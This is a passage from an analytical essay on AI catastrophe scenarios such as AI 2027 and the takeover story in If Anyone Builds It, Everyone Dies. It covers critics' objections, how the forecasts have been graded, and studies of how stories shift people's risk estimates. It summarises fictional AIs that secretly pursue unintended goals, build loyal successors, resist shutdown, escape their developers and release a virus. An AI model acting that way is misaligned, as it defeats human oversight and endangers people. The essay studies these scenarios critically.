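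The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. Over the next two years people let AI systems run weapons programs, factories and much of the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control, though only a few of them have much of it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

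The bioweapons that Pinker quoted in disbelief appear only at the end of the race version, when robots already run factories around the world and everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. Showing that the weapons wouldn't work does little to refute the scenario, because by then the AI would have plenty of other ways to kill people. A critic would do better to challenge the earlier steps, in which people give the AI that much power.

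### Why they wrote it in such detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario isn't a recommendation. They wrote it one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then threw it away and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors give two main reasons for making AI 2027 so specific. Working out the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed, and sometimes realize that a possibility was more or less likely than they had thought. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo had tried this in August 2021, with a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and AI models that reason step by step in text.

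Detail also makes it easier for people to disagree. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander as hoping that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt wrote his because he thought the team's predictions were way off.

By the conjunction rule, all this detail makes the exact story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, which is a lower standard than being probable.

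*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also contains a complete takeover story, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as an illustration, not a prediction. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, gets money and human helpers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend on AI for treatments and on robots for labor, and eventually Sable no longer needs the survivors.

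### The likeliest path can be very unlikely

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027. The team has since clarified in a note that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought events would probably move more slowly.

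The most likely year for an event can still be an unlikely one. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with smaller chances for each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 84% chance that superhuman AI won't arrive that year. Her median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

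A story can be more likely than any alternative and still be very unlikely to come true. Suppose it has 20 turning points, and at each one the writer chooses an option that has a 70% chance, whatever happened before. Every other path is less likely, since switching even one choice to a 30% alternative cuts the path's probability by more than half. But the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.7²⁰, which is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250.

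The story can still be useful, because with the same numbers there is an 89% chance that at least 12 of the 20 choices turn out to be right. When Kokotajlo introduced the scenario for the AI Futures Project, the organization he founded to write it, he said he hoped it would "rhyme with reality", meaning a partial match like this one.

### One route out of a hundred

A critic can be completely right that a scenario is impossible and still give people almost no reason to worry less. Suppose there are one hundred separate routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one of them can happen. The total risk is 50%. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, the total falls by half a percentage point, to 49.5%, or by less if another route would sometimes lead to catastrophe instead.

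A critic can lower the total much more by attacking an assumption that many routes share. Suppose 80 of the hundred routes require AI to take over AI research within a few years, and the critic persuades a reader that this is only half as likely as she thought. If nothing else changes, each of the 80 falls to 0.25%, and the total falls from 50% to 30%, the same drop as if the critic had refuted 40 routes one at a time.

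*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. It also explores whether Agent-4 would resist a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares's story has no theft by China and no committee vote. But in all three scenarios, an AI develops goals that its makers didn't intend and gains power before they can stop it. Good evidence that developers can detect and correct such goals would count against all three, whereas evidence that China can't steal a model would mostly count against one.

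### What the critics attacked

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the story vivid and effective fiction, "not a work of science". He supposed that it depends on eight developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he thought generous. Assuming for simplicity that the developments are independent, he multiplied their chances and got about 1 in 26 billion.

He was right that the exact story is extremely unlikely, and nobody on the team had said otherwise. But he conflated a step happening late, which he said would push back the whole timeline, with a step never happening, which he said would make the scenario fail. A development might have a 5% chance of arriving on schedule and a 90% chance of arriving eventually. Eight independent steps like that have a 1 in 26 billion chance of all arriving on time, but a 43% chance of all arriving eventually.

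Marcus also complained that even this story contains no "real causal mechanism" and that the AI systems simply get better from one chapter to the next. That is a little unfair, because *AI 2027* describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a company lets a model think for longer or work in teams, then trains a new model to reach the same answers faster. It also describes models that pass information to themselves as numbers instead of text, and cites a 2024 paper in which Meta researchers tried this. Marcus is more reasonable when he doubts that such methods would produce improvements that large so quickly.

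Kaveh, by contrast, thought extinction scenarios had plenty of computer science but too little about how people would be killed. Fixing either problem would require more detail, which would give other readers more to doubt. So people can still ask "how, exactly?" even after reading a complete scenario.

titotal, the blogger who tested the chess comparison, went after the model behind the dates. It forecast when AI would be able to do all of a top engineer's coding, partly by extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes T months, then even infinitely many doublings take only

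T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T.

With a first doubling of five months, AI could do tasks of any length after 50 months, however short the tasks it can do today. So the result depended mostly on an assumption about the shape of the curve, and titotal thought the team had given little reason for that assumption.

This is a more useful criticism than multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because the dates of everything later in the story depend on that model. But it barely addresses what would happen once such an AI existed. A reader who accepted everything titotal wrote should have become much less confident about 2027, but only slightly less confident about an eventual catastrophe.

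The team changed the model in July 2025, which made its median date 1.5 years later, and in December it corrected a mistake in a forecast graph. It later added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. The AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 that all three methods gave similar answers, though it acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that favored what they already believed.

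### Dates that moved in both directions

The biggest delay in the forecast dates came with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* then described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling". Within months, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again.

| When | Change in the forecast |
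|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median is 2030 |
| July 2025 | The model's median moves 1.5 years later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The team's dates move slightly earlier |
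| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress |

The change in the last row is even bigger than it looks, because that row concerns a harder milestone. The team counts AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

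Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

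The five-month lead is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors. But it is now much harder to defend Marcus's earlier claim that the scenario almost certainly underestimated the time left before general intelligence "by years if not decades".

### Checking the story against events

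*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first part of the story with actual events. The August update continued the comparison into 2026.

| What the story predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
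| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| China begins to merge its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable parts of the story were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. A July 2026 recalculation raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in grading, because the August update left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

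People grading their own forecasts also have to make choices that affect the result. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the speed shown on the team's original graph. After the team corrected the graph to match a typical run of its model, the figure was 104%. The correction was justified, but someone who had used the published graph would have expected faster progress than occurred.

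Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Marcus compared *AI 2027* to a thriller, but its record is decent for a story, even though it overestimated progress in 2025.

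### What a missed date should change

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2035. She gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so her total chance of catastrophe is 14%. In early 2026 she learns that progress is slower than the scenario predicted and lowers her estimate for automation from 60% to 50%, which lowers her total to 12.5%. In November she reads about METR's estimate and raises her own to 90%, which raises her total to 18.5%.

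This kind of evidence can't raise her estimate above 20%, because it is all about how fast AI is improving. None of the predictions in the table tests whether an AI like Agent-4 would secretly work against its makers, or whether people would let it take over factories and weapons, so the scenario could be wrong about both even if it is right about OpenAI's revenue.

A delay can be a reason to lower the 20% too, if it gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI. By the same reasoning, faster progress should raise that figure. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they consider it especially dangerous if one arrives in 2027.

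Getting a detail wrong matters less than getting a date wrong, unless much of the story depends on that detail. If China didn't merge its AI companies, OpenBrain would still have other competitors to worry about. It would matter much more if AI systems kept reasoning in honest, readable English. *AI 2027* acknowledges that people would then find it much easier to notice an AI with bad goals, and that the story would be more optimistic.

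The team checks whether events are roughly following the story, estimates their speed, and moves the later dates accordingly. If it treats every failed prediction as a delay, nothing can count against the story. The method does allow for events to go in a different direction entirely, and the team called its prediction about China a miss rather than a delay. Holding the team to this would be easier if it said in advance which misses would make it abandon the story.

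### Readers and beliefs

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade readers of its authors' beliefs. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* may make the danger worse, because AI companies can use the idea of imminent superintelligence to raise money, and the rivalry in the story could encourage hawks in America and China.

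None of these accounts measured whether reading the story changed how likely anyone thought an AI catastrophe was. A large readership doesn't show whether those estimates rose, fell or stayed the same. The race ending might frighten some readers and strike others as silly. Readers could also be more worried than other people because they were already worried when they chose to read a long story about AI.

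*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, describes in detail how things could go well. The United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI progress and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of alignment work. This exact story is very unlikely to come true, for the same reasons that *AI 2027* is. But the experiments on unpacking suggest that someone who has read only the race ending should also read this story before settling on an estimate.

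## What arguments and stories do to public estimates

Nobody asked readers of *AI 2027* for their estimates before and after reading it, but Katja Grace and Nathan Young did this with shorter texts. In 2024 they surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, which Grace calls "small and scrappy" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

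### One argument, two estimates

In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small next to an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. If the arguments had no effect and people were equally likely to move either way, a gap at least this large between the number who raised their estimate and the number who lowered it would happen about one time in fifteen. So the poll is only weak evidence that reading an argument raises estimates.

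Some of the movement was probably accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button. AI Impacts notes that hitting the same spot on a slider twice is hard. People who used the buttons, which offered ranges such as "under 1%", also gave much lower starting estimates. When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans earlier about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, although the most common was about 1%.

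One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked lower for raising estimates, though two of the real arguments ranked below it. People's ratings of how compelling an argument is are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

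The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, through dangerous new tools, rapid change or powerful people with bad aims. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. The arguments that AI systems are black boxes and that AI will have large effects were among the least effective. This ranking fits the experiments on unpacking, in which a believable cause raises estimates more than an outlandish one. People already know what misused weapons look like, so misuse is easier to believe. But only about 45 people read each argument and most of them didn't change their estimates, so the ranking could easily change in a larger poll.

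The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter offered a good explanation. People learned from the argument that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, and someone who starts at 11% and trusts experts should lower her estimate when she hears that. Speakers often cite the experts' figure to alarm people, but it can only alarm listeners whose own estimate is lower.

In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would happen by chance only about once in 80 polls. Estimates rose overall in later rounds without the counterarguments, so the list is the most likely cause of the drop, though Grace and Young didn't assign it at random. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument,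 but worried that this might just reverse the direction of the effect again. A careful reader would allow for objections even when none are listed, since nearly every argument on a disputed subject has some.

None of this tests what happens to people's estimates when someone supplies a mechanism. The poll compared general arguments with each other, and another commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* recalled that they contained no concrete examples.

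### An evening at Harvard

A longer event had a larger effect, though its audience was much less typical. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

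About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| How much they had already heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
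|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 12-point rise among newcomers is less precise than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle three were each 20 points wide, so the whole rise could come from nine of the fifteen newcomers moving up one range in the middle. The fall among experts comes from two people.

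Newcomers may have moved most because they were learning something, while the others had heard the arguments before, or because people tend to follow the first persuasive speaker they hear on a subject. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which fits either explanation. A comparison group of newcomers who heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is small could have helped distinguish the two. If that group had moved just as far in the other direction, the rise at Harvard would look less like learning.

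There was no comparison group, so it is also unclear how much of the rise the event caused. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't persuaded. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker.

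Everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether an account of how AI would kill people made any difference. To find out, someone would have to give the talk twice, once with the account and once without it.

### Stories that make a risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran two experiments that come closer to testing what a concrete story does, though neither was about AI catastrophe. They built a system that helps people write a story about their own life if some future event happened. A person fills in a form about herself, the system writes a personalized opening, and she continues the story while the system suggests the next few words.

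The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy.

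| Topic | Compared with | Feeling of closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Writing about something unrelated | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attacks | Reading an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attacks | Writing about something unrelated | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations. A difference of 0.36 means a typical person who wrote their own story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story.

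The stories made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this was because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. If they are right, a story about an AI takeover should change attitudes less as people hear more about the subject. The autumn's argument may already have made the public's attitudes harder to change.

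Neither experiment measured probability estimates. One question about closeness was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, and a person can say yes and still think the cuts are unlikely. So the results don't show that a personal story about an AI catastrophe would raise anyone's estimate of its probability, although the laboratory studies of imagining suggest it might.

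The comments people left are more useful here than the averages. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Some could picture the delay, while others thought no one with a serious illness would wait that long. Attitudes changed most in the satellite experiment, even though the most common complaint there was that the story was implausible (29 of 78), and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

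The same detail can raise one reader's estimate and lower another's, so an average change near zero could mean that a story had no effect or that it moved many people in opposite directions. Anyone testing a story about AI should report how many people raised their estimates and how many lowered them, as well as the average change.

Some participants also learned facts from their stories. About a third of the favorable comments on the satellite stories were about noticing how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Learning this gives a reader a good reason to take the risk more seriously, but a clear picture of an empty street does not by itself.

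### Concern, and the will to act

Other experiments have measured concern about AI. In one led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on how many people the problem affected. Every story raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports these results and warns that vividness can go too far, as it may have done for nuclear power in a television series about Chernobyl.

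The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one that described a hypothetical future event instead of something from the news, so it had the least evidence behind it. A reader commenting on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* thought that takeover stories seem to backfire when they are too specific, but the experiment didn't test this.

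More concern doesn't always make people want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method only ranks messages against each other, so someone who gives extinction a 15% chance could still choose the message about her children every time.

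Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. That may be true, but they tested short messages, not *AI 2027* itself.

### Devising a failure or being given one

People who ask "how, exactly?" sometimes want the other person to come up with an account, and sometimes want to read one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested both in a survey of 960 Americans about everyday failures of AI chatbots. In one of the 24 situations, you ask a chatbot for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Half of the participants said what could go wrong and how likely it was. The other half were told that the chatbot had suggested a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely that was.

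Most people in both groups thought the failure was likely. Li and colleagues don't report whether one group gave higher ratings than the other. A difference would be hard to interpret because people who devised a failure probably chose one they found believable, while the researchers chose the failures for everyone else. The researchers' failures varied widely in how likely they seemed. Everyone who read about students using AI to write their essays thought it very likely, but only one person said so about a chatbot that answered in gibberish.

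The two groups also answered different questions. People who had devised a failure judged how likely it was in a situation like the one described, while the others judged how likely the whole scenario "or something similar" was in the real world. A fairer test would show each devised failure to a second person and ask both people the same question. Any difference between their answers would then come from one of them having had to think of the failure.

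Li and colleagues suspect that realistic scenarios make risks seem more likely than abstract questions do, because people in an earlier survey who read abstract descriptions thought most risks were unlikely. But the two surveys asked different people about different problems. Most of the participants used chatbots and may have seen some of these failures themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people judge something that has never happened.

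### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about AI catastrophe with or without an explanation of how it would happen, then compared how likely they thought it was. The closest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across its three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines.

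The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a person could give a higher rating after becoming surer that AI is able to kill everyone, without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood separately in their later experiments. They varied the subject of the headlines, but never whether the headlines explained how a catastrophe would happen.

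*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefing materials described AI in human terms. It included questions about losing control of AI, but it didn't test mechanisms either.

A direct test would need at least five groups, with people assigned to them at random.

| What people read | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows what people think beforehand |
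| A general argument that AI could cause a catastrophe | Shows the effect of the argument alone |
| The argument and a typical mechanism | Shows what a believable "how" adds |
| The argument and an outlandish mechanism | Shows whether a strange "how" lowers estimates |
| The argument and as much detail about something irrelevant | Shows whether any extra detail has the same effect |

The irrelevant detail could describe how companies cool their data centers. Including it matters because people rated an argument about music as compelling, so a longer text might seem more convincing whatever it contained. Each kind of mechanism would need several examples, or the result might depend on one well-written story. A separate group should decide beforehand which mechanisms are typical and which are outlandish.

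Everyone should then estimate the chance of the same defined outcome by the same date, in the same format. Those who read a mechanism should also estimate the chance that a catastrophe happens in that way. If that number is higher than their overall estimate, they have broken the conjunction rule, and they were probably thinking about the story instead of the general question. A separate group should estimate the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, to check whether the two answers add up to 100%.

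The experiment would have to be large. To detect a difference of d percentage points four times out of five, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ d)²

people. If the standard deviation is 25 points, which is plausible for estimates this varied, a three-point difference takes about 1,100 people per group, or 5,500 in all. That is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a difference as small as the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts poll would take about 5,800 per group.

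Asking participants for an estimate beforehand as well would reduce these numbers a lot, because researchers could account for each person's initial estimate. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Asking only half of the participants beforehand would show whether this happens.

The researchers should ask participants again a few weeks later, because a change that fades within days matters much less. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately after people finished writing. The researchers should also run the experiment on a question that will be settled within a year, such as whether a certain kind of AI accident will happen, to see whether a mechanism makes estimates more accurate.

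### What an honest explanation includes

Someone who only wanted to frighten people could use much of this research as a guide. They would choose an audience new to the subject, describe one victim of an AI-designed weapon and leave out the counterarguments. An honest speaker needs different rules. Those below are based on what a listener needs to judge the claim, and nobody has tested how well they work.

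Someone asked how AI would cause a catastrophe should state her overall estimate separately from the story, and preferably before it. Suppose she gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100, counting permanent loss of control as well as extinction. She says that first, then explains that about a fifth of that risk, or 2%, comes from engineered disease. Finally, she tells a story in which an AI pays a laboratory to make a virus without revealing what it is, and says she gives this version about 1 chance in 1,000.

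A listener who rejects only the part about the laboratory then has reason to lower her 10% estimate by a tenth of a percentage point, while one who thinks no disease could cause the catastrophe can lower hers by two points.

Many speakers can't give a number for each route, but they can still say whether a story accounts for most of the risk they see or a small part of it. If they can't say even that, they should explain that the story shows only that a route might exist. Small chances are also easier to understand when given both as a percentage and as "1 in X", since people gave such different answers when asked for each.

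The speaker should tell a story that is typical of what she expects. If she thinks people will most likely hand over control gradually, she should describe that, even if a plague would hold the audience's attention better. She should choose a route by her own estimate of its likelihood, not by how familiar it is from films, as robot armies are. When no single route accounts for much of the risk, two or three short examples of different kinds are more honest than one long one. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes, so she may lose less by following this rule than she fears. If she shouldn't publish the typical route in detail, an outline is enough.

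She should also give the best objection and say what could prevent the catastrophe. The first AI Impacts poll suggests that this will lower some people's estimates, but an argument that persuades people only when they don't hear the objections shouldn't have persuaded them. But adding a happy ending isn't a reliable way to balance a frightening story. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate messages, showing contrasting futures in one message may have made the good one seem less achievable.

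It also helps to find out what the listener doubts. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons people gave for rejecting a 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 23.4% of these people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others thought that different threats were more urgent, and a better account of how AI could kill everyone wouldn't address that objection.

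## Having experts write scenarios and then judge their probability

A planned process for getting probabilities from experts is called elicitation. One popular method is to have the experts work through many possible futures in detail before they give any numbers. Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, since someone who has imagined several futures should be less sure of the one she expected.

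The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts, and it didn't work as the consultants promise. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Totals above 100%

When Quebec was considering independence, Tetlock first asked experts simply whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into more specific ones. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, these combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. When the experts gave each specific outcome a probability, their totals averaged 158%.

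This is subadditivity again, but it is more embarrassing here because each of Tetlock's experts judged all the outcomes, while each physician who judged the heart attack patient saw only one. In a post on Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that the stories are so vivid and plausible that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

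The experts who usually forecast best made the biggest mistakes. Tetlock distinguishes hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, from foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes are generally more accurate, but their probabilities in the Canadian exercise added up to 209% on average. Caplan says foxes who specialized in the topic were affected most. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that imagining change raised estimates more than imagining the status quo did, and that more detail made the problem worse. An AI safety researcher who writes takeover scenarios may well be a fox with specialist knowledge, and she is describing an enormous change in detail.

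Making people adjust their estimates until they total 100% doesn't remove the distortion. The figures below are invented, except for the 158%.

| Outcome | First estimate | After writing scenarios | Divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 80% | 51% |
| Quebec leaves peacefully | 15% | 35% | 22% |
| Quebec leaves after a bitter conflict | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| The whole country breaks apart | 5% | 18% | 11% |
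| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The last column is consistent with the laws of probability, but the chance of some kind of breakup has risen from 30% to 49% even though this expert learned nothing new about Canada. The least likely outcomes had gained the most in proportion, so they kept much of their gain after the adjustment.

When Tetlock's hedgehogs had to correct their totals, they tended to return to their first estimates, while foxes moved toward the new ones. Collins reports that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited, and the Canadian case is a good reason for caution. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who raised her estimate of a breakup may have been closer to the truth than the outcome suggests.

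The hedgehogs' resistance to the exercise isn't a sign of good judgment either. Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001, online 2017) found that experts strongly committed to one theory were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently. Someone who dismisses every alternative can easily keep her probabilities adding up to 100%, even if her favorite outcome is wrong.

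### Scenario training with a warning

Tetlock later worked on the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency. There, he and his colleagues had a chance to teach scenario thinking and warn about the mistake his experts had made.

In the first year of the tournament, 2011–12, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to a course on scenarios, a course on probability or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to let the probabilities of a set of outcomes add up to more than 100% when exactly one of them must happen. The probability course taught them to check how often similar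 events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

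Both courses made forecasters more accurate, and probability training helped more than scenario training. The table gives simple averages across people who worked alone, people who could see the crowd's forecasts and people who worked in teams.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
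| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. Thinking of more possibilities may help most when a question is new and there is little news to go on. That would be encouraging for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because experts making them are always in a similar position.

Scenario training looks slightly better in a later analysis, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). It improved first-year scores by 11% and probability training improved them by 10%, with no reliable difference between the two. The analysis included only the 384 forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions, about a quarter as many as Mellers and colleagues had. The larger sample is the better guide to which course was best, but scenario training was better than no training in both analyses.

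So scenario thinking doesn't have to make forecasts worse. But we can't tell from the tournament whether the warning protected people, because every group that learned to write scenarios also got the warning. Most of the questions also had only two possible outcomes, and forecasters entered a single probability for the event, so their answers couldn't have added up to 158%. They also weren't writing long stories about each question.

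The questions were also much easier to check than questions about AI catastrophe. They stayed open for 102 days on average and covered events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Comparing an event with similar past events was most clearly associated with accuracy, while thinking about accidents and wildcards made no detectable difference. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare, so experts estimating the risk must either do without such comparisons or argue about which other events are similar enough.

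### Separating the writers from the judges

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine these estimates into a summary, and the teams would start again, so that each round can improve the next.

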